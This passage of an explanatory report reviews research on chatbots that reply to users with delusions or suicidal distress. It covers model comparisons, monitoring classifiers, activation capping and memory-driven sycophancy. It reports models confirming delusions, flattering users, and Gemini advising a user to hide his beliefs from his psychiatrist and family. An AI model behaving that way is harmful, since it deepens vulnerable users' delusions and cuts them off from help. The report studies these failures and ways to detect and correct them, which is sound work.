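Hopelessness needs different wording again. If the assistant tells the man who calls himself a burden, "Of course things will get better," it claims knowledge that it doesn't have. It could instead acknowledge how bleak things feel, question his certainty and ask specific questions: "It feels as if nothing can change. I don't think anyone can know that. What happened today? And have you been having thoughts of ending your life?" Studies of chatbot wording have concentrated on delusions, so there is less evidence for this example. In all these cases the assistant has to judge the user's state before choosing its words, and its judgment may be wrong.

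### Five models and one long conversation

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, examined how models reply to a user with a delusion and whether a long conversation history changes their replies. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe the world is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and was helping Lee log evidence for the simulation. The team then gave this transcript to five other models as if it were their own conversation with Lee.

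One of 16 test prompts followed the transcript. Lee asked, for example, about stopping his medication or cutting off his family, and in one prompt he hinted at suicide by comparing his body to a chrysalis. The models also received 12 of the prompts both with no history and with only the first 50 turns. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and on four protective ones, such as offering other explanations or directing Lee to outside help.

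| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risk was already 1.65 with no history and did not change significantly |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 at 50 turns, then dipped to 2.47 |
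| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 at 50 turns, then levelled off |

In the toy model of the loop, earlier endorsements always make another endorsement more likely. GPT-4o and Gemini behaved that way, but the same history had the opposite effect on Claude and GPT-5.2, apparently because it gave them more signs that Lee was unwell. With no history, GPT-5.2 offered him perceptual tests that might disprove the simulation, but after 50 turns it declined to design any. A convinced user can fit the result of almost any such test into the theory.

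Flattery had surprisingly little to do with the risk. The raters scored praise separately, and it did not consistently rise and fall with the risky behaviours. Many of the worst replies took the simulation for granted and carried on from there. Grok also added a lot of its own material. In an interview with Futurism, Nicholls compared it to an improv partner who says "yes, and", which he thinks matters because it changes who is constructing the delusion. Removing compliments from a reply would not stop it from accepting the delusion or adding to it.

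In its better replies, Claude tended to stop the exchange first ("Lee, I need to pause here"), then describe Lee's experiences as possible symptoms, drop the Anima persona and admit that earlier replies had fed the belief. It then directed him to other people while making clear that he could keep talking to it. The admission probably matters most after a long conversation, because a user who has heard 100 turns of agreement will want to know what has changed. GPT-5.2 sometimes reinterpreted the earlier conversation as metaphor instead, which Nicholls and colleagues think could feel like gaslighting. They did not test either approach on real users.

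GPT-5.2 also refused a request well. When Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, GPT-5.2 declined to present the simulation as true and instead drafted a letter telling them that his thoughts had been frightening and that he needed support. This addressed what he needed from his family without affirming his belief.

The contrast between the models is large, but it comes from a single conversation about a single delusion, with one reply for each combination of prompt and history. The team also tested the models through the developer API, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports large differences between API replies and those in the ordinary chat interface for ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. *DelusionEval* (2026) reports a similar ranking for newer models, with Claude Opus 4.7 endorsing delusions at a rate of 12.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 32.1% and Grok 4.20 at 62.3%. Even a rate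 of 12.3% would mean many bad replies in a conversation of several hundred turns.

### Discouraging the act while accepting the delusion

When the conversation history was long, Gemini often tried to keep Lee safe without questioning his belief in the simulation. It urged him to stay on his mood stabilisers, saying they protected his ability to catalogue glitches. When he described suicide as a release, it argued that destroying the "hardware" would take him offline.

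This approach has some merit because a man close to suicide may reject anything that sounds like disbelief, and an argument he accepts might keep him alive until help arrives. But the protection depends on the details of his delusion. If Lee decides that Gemini has misunderstood how the simulation works, he loses his reason to stay alive, and the reply has confirmed the premise that made death look like a release. Nicholls and colleagues draw on the psychologist Brendan Maher, who argued that people with delusions often reason soundly from a mistaken premise. If so, someone who still believes the premise can keep finding new reasons to act on it.

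Gemini also discouraged Lee from revealing the delusion to people who might have questioned it. It advised him not to describe his "Awakening" to his psychiatrist, and it refused to write the letter to his family, saying they might try to medicate him.

A reply can borrow a user's imagery without confirming the user's claims. Claude answered the chrysalis comparison by pointing out that metamorphosis continues a life rather than ending it, which is true whether or not the world is a simulation. In another reply, though, Claude assured Lee that the awakening was real and argued only against gathering followers. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the reason for staying safe would still hold if the user's belief were false. "Don't confront your colleagues, or you'll tip them off" fails this test, while "Don't confront them tonight, because you've barely slept and a row would be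 hard to undo" passes.

### Recognising distress without acting on it

Lee was both distressed and deluded, so we can't tell from his conversations which of the two made the models fail. Aquilina and colleagues separated the two by building 30 fictional personas from 40 reports of real cases and running each persona in two versions with the same schedule of worsening distress. Only one version had a delusion, which was about a conscious AI, a romance with the AI or a spiritual mission. A language model played the users in 16-turn conversations, and six other models replied. The experiments produced 4,200 conversations in total. An automated judge scored the replies, and its safety scores agreed well with those of human annotators.

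Every model was scored as confirming a delusion in fewer than 6% of turns when the conversation contained none. When the conversation did contain a delusion, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 stayed below 5%, but Llama-3.3-70B reached 41% and three smaller open models reached 53% to 61%.

In the last four turns of each conversation, the user hinted at self-harm, suicide or harming someone else. The small model OLMo-3-7B directed the user to help at least once in 66% of the conversations without a delusion and in only 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%. The delusion changed how the models responded to distress that they could still identify. When Aquilina and colleagues had the models assess the user's distress before replying, the models rated it as moderate in at least 88% of these turns, with or without a delusion.

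Sympathetic replies can still be unsafe. In the delusional conversations, 73% to 81% of the open models' emotionally validating replies also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with 28% to 38% in the matched conversations without delusions. Long runs of replies that accepted the user's premises correlated with fewer referrals to help in the delusional conversations (−0.44) and slightly more in the matched ones (+0.26). Long runs of emotional validation correlated with fewer referrals in both. Aquilina and colleagues attribute the failure to accepting the user's premises rather than to validation, but the last result suggests that sympathy can also be a problem if it continues for many turns without leading to a next step.

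Instructions to the open models helped most when they covered both the user's belief and how to reply. Having a model assess the user's distress made harmful replies less common in ordinary conversations, but not in those involving a delusion. Models confirmed delusions less when they first assessed whether the user was delusional and then wrote themselves guidance on how to respond. But these assessments were unreliable. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the non-delusional ones.

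None of the personas had a persecutory delusion, so the results may not hold for someone who thinks her colleagues are watching her. The psychiatrists' recordings are closer to her case, since nine of the 14 patients recorded had persecutory delusions.

### The case against bluntness

A reply can avoid endorsing a delusion and still dismiss the user's emotions. On a scale from 0 to 2 for this kind of dismissal, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.38, although human and automated ratings agreed only weakly on this measure.

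Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that a sudden refusal can harm the user, and they call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm." For example, someone might confide in a chatbot that has seemed attentive for an hour, then mention self-harm and receive a scripted refusal and a helpline number. They may feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to seek help anywhere. Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist ending treatment without any transition, which the profession regards as abandonment.

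The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Ni and Yang present no new data and describe their paper as a conceptual framework. Apart from reports by others, their main example is one anonymised post on the social network RedNote, by a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" until a safety warning interrupted the conversation. Nobody knows how the user would have felt an hour later without the interruption. Lüllmann and Lincoln's experiment offers some support, since many of the students found the contradicting clinician invalidating or offensive. That support is indirect because she did not refuse to talk to them.

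Ni and Yang propose that the assistant should explain its limits early on, acknowledge the feeling, say plainly that a safety rule applies, offer at least two next steps and check that the plan suits the user. Most of this seems worth doing even on weak evidence, because it has little downside. Their advice to match the intensity of the user's emotion is more doubtful. Nicholls and colleagues count lowering the intensity as protective, and an excited reply is unlikely to help someone in a manic state. Some refusals should also stay blunt. If someone asks how much of a drug would be fatal, the assistant should clearly refuse to answer that question but keep talking to them and, if the danger is immediate, bring in other people.

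### Whether evidence can shift the belief

Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that a chatbot can sometimes argue people out of a false belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Some then discussed the theory for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against it with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. In a follow-up by Boissin and colleagues (2025) with 955 people, the conversations also reduced belief, whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

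These results suggest that evidence can still sway people who are already convinced, but they probably apply only partly to delusions. A chatbot can draw on public records to answer someone who thinks the moon landings were faked, but it has no record of the particular car and the particular silence that the woman's belief is about. It can suggest other explanations, but it can't show her that one of them is true. The participants were also volunteers from the general public, and many still held their belief to some degree afterwards. The modest results of cognitive therapy suggest that delusions are harder to shift, even with a trained therapist.

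The method may carry over better than the size of the effect. The chatbot responded to the reasons each person gave, which a standard rebuttal can't do. For the woman, that would mean asking what the silence was like and what else was going on in the office that day. This seems most promising while she is still only half sure.

### Whether people want the better reply

Users may prefer a more agreeable reply even when the corrective one is well worded. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. They also rated their likelihood of using the sycophantic model again for similar questions 13% higher. Both differences appeared in hypothetical and live conversations.

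Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior, and these participants were not delusional. Someone who badly wants to be believed may well find agreement more appealing. She can also take her question to another chatbot, and Nicholls and colleagues warn that users who seek validation may gravitate towards more permissive models.

A corrective reply can be popular. Between 70% and 80% of Lüllmann and Lincoln's students felt more comfortable with the understanding clinician and trusted her more, and her approach was probably better. But a high rating can mean that the user felt understood or that they felt agreed with. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that models may need training examples that distinguish the two by favouring replies that validate the distress without endorsing the belief.

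## Detecting a worsening conversation and changing the next reply

A well-worded reply helps only if something prompts the assistant to give it, and a model that has already gone along with a false belief for fifty turns is unlikely to stop by itself. A developer can instead run separate software that checks the conversation as it unfolds and changes the next reply when things seem to be getting worse. The model's parameters stay as they are. The software works in a loop:

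1. It scores the latest message or reply for signs of trouble.
2. It compares the score with earlier ones, to separate a trend from one odd sentence.
3. It chooses an action, such as adding a warning to the context, rewriting the reply or passing the conversation to another model.
4. It scores the next turn, then keeps, strengthens or drops the action.

When the woman who fears her colleagues writes that they have accessed her phone, the score might rise. The software could then add to the context an instruction to take extra care, and her next message would be the first hint of whether the instruction had helped.

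### A score for delusional language

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, tested such a loop with a score learned from Reddit. They took 1,500 posts from communities where people describe paranoia, voices or a sense of unreality, and 1,500 from communities about subjects such as cooking, physics and DIY. A small language model turned each post into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a logistic regression learned to tell the two groups apart:

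DelusionScore = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b))),

where x is the list of 384 numbers, and w and b are the weights and the constant that the regression fits. The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that a text belongs with the first group. On a quarter of the posts, which the team had held back for testing, precision was 0.94 and recall 0.88. In other words, 94% of the posts that the classifier flagged came from the delusion-related communities, and it flagged 88% of the posts that did.

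An assistant would have to tell a paranoid message from a merely worried one, which is harder than this test. The test checks where a post appeared, not whether its author was deluded, and a post about hearing voices is easy to tell from one about heat transfer. The labels are also rough: two annotators who judged 100 posts by their content agreed with the community label 80% of the time. Some of the communities are about depersonalisation, and people with that condition often know that the unreality is only a feeling. On another 100 samples that two of the researchers rated by hand, the score's accuracy was 0.76.

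The team simulated 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in the delusion-related communities, along with a matched comparison group. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, imitated each user from five of their old posts. It talked as that user to GPT-5 and to small Llama and Qwen models for 34 turns, which in the published examples means 17 messages from each side.

With GPT-5, the scores of the simulated users from the delusion-related communities rose by 0.021 a turn, while those of the comparison group fell by 0.013. Over 17 messages, that rise adds up to about a third of the scale. When the team put the score of the user's latest message into the prompt before every reply, the slope for the delusion-related group went from +0.021 to −0.019 with GPT-5, from +0.018 to −0.019 with Llama, and from +0.020 to −0.017 with Qwen.

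The short added prompt gave the model the score and told it to respond "accordingly", without saying what that meant. In one pair of examples, a user claims that a site's moderators are targeting them. Without the score, the model calls this alarming and asks what other patterns the user has noticed. When given the score, it says it cannot confirm what the moderators intend, and offers to explain how moderation works or help the user find support. A developer could add such a prompt to almost any chatbot, since doing so requires no retraining or access to the model's internals.

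The same score both steers the model and measures success, which is a problem because the score can fall without the user feeling any less targeted. A user who accepts the offer to hear how moderation works will start to write like someone on a technical forum, and that alone will lower the score. Shimgekar and colleagues partly address this with a human check. Two annotators read 100 conversations and judged whether the delusional language was decreasing. Their judgments matched the presence or absence of the intervention in 88% of cases, so the fall is probably not just a quirk of the classifier. But GPT-5-nano wrote the text they judged, and a language model may write calmer text simply because the text before it is calmer.

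The evidence that scores rise without the intervention is also weaker than it looks. When the team repeated the analysis without matching the two groups of users, GPT-5's slope was −0.001, so there was no rise to correct. The intervention still made the scores fall faster, by 0.025 a turn. In the 34-turn conversations with Qwen, these users' average score was 0.72 without the intervention and 0.54 with it, compared with 0.37 for the comparison group, so the intervention closed about half the gap.

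### How long to wait for a trend

One of the published conversations shows why the second step of the loop is difficult. A simulated user describes an imaginary café that feels more and more real, and the first nine messages score 0.42, 0.45, 0.41, 0.68, 0.37, 0.78, 0.74, 0.76 and 0.82. If the software acts whenever a single score passes 0.6, it acts on the fourth message and stops on the fifth, though the user has not obviously improved.

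A running average is steadier. Let

m(t) = 0.7·m(t−1) + 0.3·x(t),

where x(t) is the latest score and m starts at the first one. This average passes 0.6 only at the seventh message. By then, GPT-5 has already told the user that the café "truly sounds like memory rather than fantasy". The weights here are only an example, but any smoothing that filters out stray scores also delays the correction.

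A monitor that responded only to rising scores would miss conversations that are bad from the start and stay that way, because their trend is flat. The software needs to respond to high scores as well as rising ones.

### Scoring the assistant's replies

The score can also apply to the assistant's reply, which the developer controls. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored replies using a system called SIM-VAIL. They looked for replies that would be supportive in most settings but reinforce a particular user's problem, such as reassurance for someone with a compulsive need for it.

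The team wrote 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user and was instructed to stay in character while trying to draw out an unsafe reply. It held three conversations per profile with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Other runs of Claude models then scored the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, including an overall rating for concerning behaviour.

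Concerning behaviour was most common with users who had psychosis or mania and least common with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. It generally increased as conversations went on. The team sorted the conversations into four patterns: low risk throughout, a gradual rise, an early rise that persisted, and a rise followed by recovery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest as a chatbot, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 scored highest. Claude also scored lowest (1.9) when GPT-5 took over as both user and judge, so bias toward related models doesn't explain its rank.

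To check the automated judge, 27 doctors gave 488 ratings to a sample of single exchanges. The judge's scores correlated with an individual doctor's at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors. Weilnhammer and colleagues reasonably conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as another clinician, but the doctors agreed little with each other, and most did not state a specialty. The judge agreed better with one of the paper's own psychiatrists, who rated whole conversations (an intraclass correlation of 0.73). Some of the doctors' disagreement may come from having only one exchange to rate at a time, a limitation shared by any turn-by-turn monitor that ignores the history.

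The most useful part for correction is an experiment on conversations that had already gone wrong. In each conversation, the team found the first reply that scored 7 or more and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite it to be calmer and safer. They then used the same chatbot to continue the conversation twice, once from the original reply and once from the rewrite. The number of such conversations is 482 in the paper's figure but 518 in its methods section.

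The rewrite made the chatbot's next reply less concerning, and the difference was still detectable five turns later, with no significant sign of fading. This is good evidence that a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones, because the two versions initially differed only in the edited reply. It supports what Mehta and colleagues inferred from real chat logs.

The average effect over those five turns was −0.41 on a scale of 1 to 10, so a single rewrite probably leaves most of these conversations far from safe. In a companion experiment, the team rewrote the user's message instead and regenerated the reply. Dividing each test's t statistic by the square root of 482 gives a standardised effect of about 1.7 for the user's message and 0.4 for the chatbot's. The user's latest message matters more, but the software can't edit it, so it would have to keep correcting replies for as long as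 the user keeps returning to the belief.

The simulated user was also instructed to keep pushing for an unsafe reply, which a real person might not do. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that products could score each reply and soften a risky one before the user sees it. But they built SIM-VAIL to compare models, and they warn against using it to predict the risk to an individual.

### A second model that advises the first

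Giving the chatbot advice is less intrusive than rewriting its replies, because the chatbot still writes them. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a monitor that reads the conversation after every three turns. One part looks for signs of distress, another looks for distorted thinking, and a third suggests where to take the conversation. A manager combines their notes into brief guidance for the chatbot.

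The researchers tested the monitor on two characters from Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional personas: a domineering chief executive called Alex Volkov and a man possessed by a demon. GPT-4o played depressed patients and filled in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, before and after each chat. A rise of at least five points counts as clinically meaningful. Without the monitor, 9.4% of the simulated patients who talked to Volkov and 4.2% of those who talked to the possessed man had such a rise, compared with none when the monitor was used.

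These percentages come from very few conversations. In the team's main evaluation, each character had 24 conversations per disorder (eight with each of three patients), so one conversation is 4.2%. The demon result may reflect a single conversation. The paper also gives higher starting rates elsewhere, 29.2% for Volkov and 8.3% for the demon, so the rate without the monitor varied a lot between runs. A PHQ-9 score is also an odd outcome to use here, because the questionnaire covers the past two weeks and a language model has no such period to report on.

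Qiu and colleagues tested the monitor only on depression, not on delusions, which were the hardest case. When they tested the characters without the monitor, scores on a delusion questionnaire worsened in more than 90% of conversations, compared with 34% to 45% for depression. The monitor also checks only every three turns, so a user who mentions suicide just after a check will get two or three replies before the next one.

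### Passing the conversation to another model

The software could send a worsening conversation to a model that handles delusions better. Weilnhammer and colleagues mention this but did not test it. The nearest evidence comes from *DelusionEval*, which replays real conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals and collects new replies from different models. Given the same conversation histories, GPT-4o produced replies with delusional content 50.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 15.6% of the time, so switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 midway would probably help.

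The original replies in those transcripts, mostly from GPT-4o, had a rate of 86.2%. The rate with GPT-5.4 was 15.6%, but the change of model explains only part of the drop. The researchers had picked these conversations because they contained harmful replies, and running GPT-4o again was enough to lower the rate to 50.3%. Any company that measures its router by comparing flagged replies with their replacements will have the same problem, so it should also regenerate the flagged replies with the original model and use those as the baseline.

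The choice of model also depends on the type of risk. Within the Claude family, *DelusionEval* found that larger models did better on some of the behaviours it tracks but not all. Relational behaviours, such as romantic affinity with the user, appeared in 13.6% of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5, 27.0% from the larger Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.1% from GPT-5.4. A router would need to distinguish between a user who is forming a theory and one who is forming an attachment, and it can't do that from a single risk score.

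Someone who has talked to a warm companion for weeks may notice if a new model suddenly takes a cooler tone, and might feel abandoned, much as Ni and Yang fear with abrupt refusals. The new model could tell the user that the tone has changed and why.

### Steering the model's internal activations

A developer with access to the model's internals can intervene before the model produces its reply. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models answer questions both as themselves and as characters such as a consultant, a prophet and a ghost. For each model, they averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average over the characters from the model's normal average. The result is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position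 along this direction indicates how closely it is behaving like its usual self.

In simulated conversations about coding, the models stayed near the assistant end. They drifted away when users talked about emotional troubles or pressed them about the models' consciousness. In one such conversation, Qwen 3 32B told a user whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality."

Lu and colleagues limit the drift with a method called activation capping. At selected layers, it replaces the activations h by

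h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis (taken here to have length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position has drifted to 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and moves the model back to 5. The method leaves everything about the activations except this one direction untouched, and acts only when the model has drifted.

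Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use role-play to try to make the model misbehave. The models did no worse on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The evidence for users in distress is limited to a few case studies. When the team replayed the conversation about consciousness with capping, Qwen hedged and no longer reinforced the user's theory. In another replay, Llama 3.3 70B recognised suicidal thoughts that it had encouraged without capping. The replays kept the users' messages the same, so they can't show how anyone would respond to the changed replies.

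A model can also reinforce a belief without drifting out of character. The researchers found that practical how-to questions keep a model at the assistant end of the axis. If the woman asks for a checklist to find out whether her phone is tapped, a model could stay calm, methodical and in character while treating the tap as a fact. Capping would probably not prevent that. It seems better suited to the mystical or romantic spirals in many of the reported cases.

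### Restarting with a clean context

The software could also discard the conversation so far and have the model answer only the latest message. No published experiment seems to test this directly, but *DelusionEval* reports that models behaved worse with a longer history, and a reset would remove whatever in that history causes this. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation to the usual history, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and of relational replies by about six, even after the researchers adjusted for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way.

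A reset would also remove the warning signs. Nicholls and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became safer when they read more of Lee's conversation. Without the history, "I think I'm ready to leave" could be about leaving a party. A reset therefore makes more sense for a model that tends to follow its own earlier replies than for one that uses the history to recognise illness.

A partial reset might avoid the worst of this. The software could remove or rewrite the chatbot's endorsements and keep the user's own words, perhaps with a short note on what she has said about sleep, danger and other people. The rewriting experiment with SIM-VAIL comes closest to testing this, though it changed only one reply. The user would still remember the old replies, so the assistant would also have to admit they were mistaken.

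### How many alarms would be false

All of these actions need a trigger, and harmful states are so rare that most of even a good trigger's alarms will be false. The reported figures for DelusionScore illustrate the problem. In a balanced test with 100 delusion-related posts and 100 others, a recall of 0.88 means that the classifier flags 88 of the delusion-related posts. If these make up 94% of all its flags, it flags 88/0.94 ≈ 93.6 posts in total. About 5.6 of the 100 other posts are therefore flagged wrongly, a false positive rate of about 5.6%.

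In the earlier example of a million users, 0.07%, or 700, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At those rates, the classifier would flag 616 of them, along with about 56,100 of the other 999,300 users. That is about 91 false alarms for each correct flag.

The calculation mixes units, because the classifier scores posts and the 0.07% is a share of users. The result also depends on which of the paper's figures one trusts. The reported balanced accuracy of 0.93 implies a false positive rate of about 2%, which doesn't fit the other two figures if the test set was balanced. The classifier wrongly flagged 32% of the ordinary hand-rated samples. The table shows the result per million users or messages under each assumption.

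| Assumption | True flags | False flags | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported precision and recall, 0.07% of users affected | 616 | about 56,100 | 91 |
| Reported balanced accuracy and recall, 0.07% of users affected | 616 | about 20,000 | 32 |
| Hand-rated samples (recall 0.82, false positives 32%), 0.07% of users affected | 574 | about 320,000 | 557 |
| Reported precision and recall, 0.01% of messages affected | 88 | about 56,200 | 638 |

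The last row uses OpenAI's estimate for messages, which suits a classifier of posts better than an estimate for users. The false-flag rate can be even higher when counted by user, if one flagged message is enough to flag the person. Someone who sends 20 ordinary messages in a week would have a 69% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent.

Waiting for several flags helps in principle. Before any flag, the odds that a user is affected are about 1 to 1,430. Each flag multiplies the odds by 0.88/0.056, or roughly 16, so one flag brings them to 1 to 91, a second to about 1 to 6 and a third to nearly 3 to 1. But this calculation again assumes that the errors are independent, and they won't be. A novelist working on a thriller about surveillance could set off the classifier with every message, and the tenth flag would add little evidence beyond the first. Affected users may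 also not trigger three flags in quick succession. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, people who had reported harm showed delusional thinking in only 15.5% of their messages.

A monitor can still be useful. A stronger model that reads the whole conversation may well do better than a regression on single posts, and a company can raise the threshold if it accepts more misses. But the false positive rate would have to fall from 5.6% to about 0.06% for there to be only one false alarm per true one at the same recall.

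### What a weak signal can justify

A flag that is wrong 99% of the time can still be worth acting on if the action is mild enough. Let p be the probability that a flagged user needs the change, B the benefit to a user who does, and C the harm to one who doesn't. The change does more good than harm on average when

p·B > (1 − p)·C, or equivalently C/B < p/(1 − p).

Under the first assumption in the table, p/(1 − p) is 1/91 for users flagged by DelusionScore. The change is therefore worth making if the harm to a wrongly flagged user is less than 1/91 of the benefit to a rightly flagged one.

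Suppose that a careful question such as "What else could it have been?" brings 100 units of benefit to someone who is losing touch with reality, and half a unit of irritation to anyone else. The ratio of harm to benefit is 1/200, so the question passes. A message to a relative might bring 300 units of benefit if it is needed, and 30 units of embarrassment and lost trust if it isn't. Its ratio is 1/10, so it fails, even though it would help far more than the question when needed. Sending it would be justified only if the probability that it was needed were at least 9%. These numbers are invented, but the message would still fail if the harm of sending it unnecessarily were only a fifth as large.

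C is lower when the change can be undone. If the assistant becomes more cautious and the next few messages are clearly about a novel, the software can drop the caution, and the only harm is one slightly stiff reply, but nobody can take back a message to a relative. Asking a good question also provides evidence, because the user's answer may show that she has already thought of three ordinary explanations for the click, or that she has stopped using her phone.

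Some changes are harmless enough to apply to everyone, without a detector. Among users whom the classifier doesn't flag, the odds of being affected are about 1 to 11,200, so a change with a C/B below 1/11,200 belongs in the assistant's normal behaviour. Declining to confirm that strangers are spying on someone may well qualify. The flag makes a difference only for changes that have a C/B between 1/11,200 and 1/91, such as a slower pace, a question about sleep or a switch to a more careful model.

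This argument could mislead a developer in two ways. First, small burdens recur. The novelist who gets a question about her sleep after every chapter has reason to be annoyed, so the software should stop asking once she has answered. Second, B is a guess, because no one has measured how much a careful question helps a real person with a growing delusion. If it doesn't help, even a trivial burden is too much.

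An explicit statement of danger, such as a user writing that she has the pills in front of her, is much stronger evidence than a raised score, and acting on it may save her life. Both sides of the inequality therefore favour a stronger response, even at the risk of offending someone who was quoting a song.

### Inferring a user's state of mind

Any assistant that slows down for a frightened user has in some sense inferred that she is frightened, but a DelusionScore turns that inference into a number that a company can store, combine with other data or pass on. Shimgekar and colleagues describe such signals as close to health data and warn that others could use these signals to exploit vulnerable people, for instance through targeted advertising. They call for consent and for clear communication about what the system infers and how it uses the result.

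The false alarms strengthen the case for privacy. On the figures above, if a company stored every flag for a possible delusion, about 99 in 100 of those records would be wrong. A wrong flag does little damage if it changes only one reply, but in a permanent record it could affect how the assistant treats the user for months, or reach an insurer or a court. A developer could avoid most of this harm by keeping the score only until the conversation ends and using it only to choose the next reply.

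Scoring the assistant can also reduce how much the system infers about the user. A position on the Assistant Axis describes the model, and a rule such as "don't confirm that someone is being followed without evidence" applies whoever the user is. But a judge still needs the user's messages to tell whether a reply is dangerous, and a run of flagged replies is evidence about the user.

Consent is hardest to obtain from the people who most need the monitor. If the assistant tells the woman, in the middle of the night, that software is checking her messages for signs of delusion, she will learn that something really is watching her. Hiding it would be worse, because if she found out later, she would be right that the assistant had kept it from her. A company could explain the monitor in plain words when someone first uses the assistant, rather than in the terms of service, which hardly anyone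 reads. It could also say what it can and cannot do with the result, and let them choose which actions it may take. Most people will make that choice more easily when they are calm than during a crisis.

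## Memory and instructions the user sets in advance

A choice the woman makes while calm only helps if it is available to the assistant on the night she needs it. The software can save that choice in memory for later conversations, but it can also save her belief that her colleagues are watching her.

### How a remark becomes a memory

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, describe how typical memory systems work. Counting storage separately, there are four steps:

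1. **Extraction.** A language model reads a conversation and writes short notes about the user, such as "is vegetarian".
2. **Storage.** The software keeps the notes as plain text or as a graph of linked facts, in some systems with the period they apply to.
3. **Retrieval.** In a later conversation, the software picks out the notes that resemble the new message, or simply takes all of them.
4. **Insertion.** The software puts those notes into the context, often as a bulleted list above the user's question.

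Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the simplest version as

p = [M ‖ q],

where M is the full set of notes, q is the new message and ‖ means that the software joins the two. They believe that the major assistants work roughly like this, partly because people have managed to extract the hidden instructions.

Extraction loses the most information. The woman may have written forty messages about the silence, the car and her lack of sleep, and the assistant may have answered every one with careful doubt. If extraction reduces all of that to one line about surveillance, the assistant has only that line to draw on in a later reply.

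### What memory does to sycophancy

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students in the United States use the study's chatbot for their ordinary queries for two weeks. The team then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered either with no context, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations.

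| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full conversations (percentage points) | Change with a memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile may not be the whole cause, because it came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction matters more than the context. Llama's rate also rose by 15 points when the team gave it unrelated synthetic conversations, so some of its increase has nothing to do with the user. The result for GPT-5.1 shows that a memory profile does not always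 make a model more agreeable.

However, few of the students' notes can have had much to do with the conflicts. Bensal and colleagues tested notes that bear directly on the question. They took 598 questions about science, medicine and moral choices, and had a language model play a user who defends a wrong answer in a short conversation. The model under test then answered the question with either the full conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system had made from it. Their measure of sycophancy is

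S = (questions that switch to the user's wrong answer) / (questions the model gets right with no context),

where only questions in the bottom group can count in the top one.

On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of cases with the full conversation and in 41.2% with notes from a system called Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%, and the rates for all five models increased. The effect was far smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%. A model can check a claim about chemistry against what it learned in training, but its training didn't cover the woman's office, so her belief may be closer to the moral questions in this respect.

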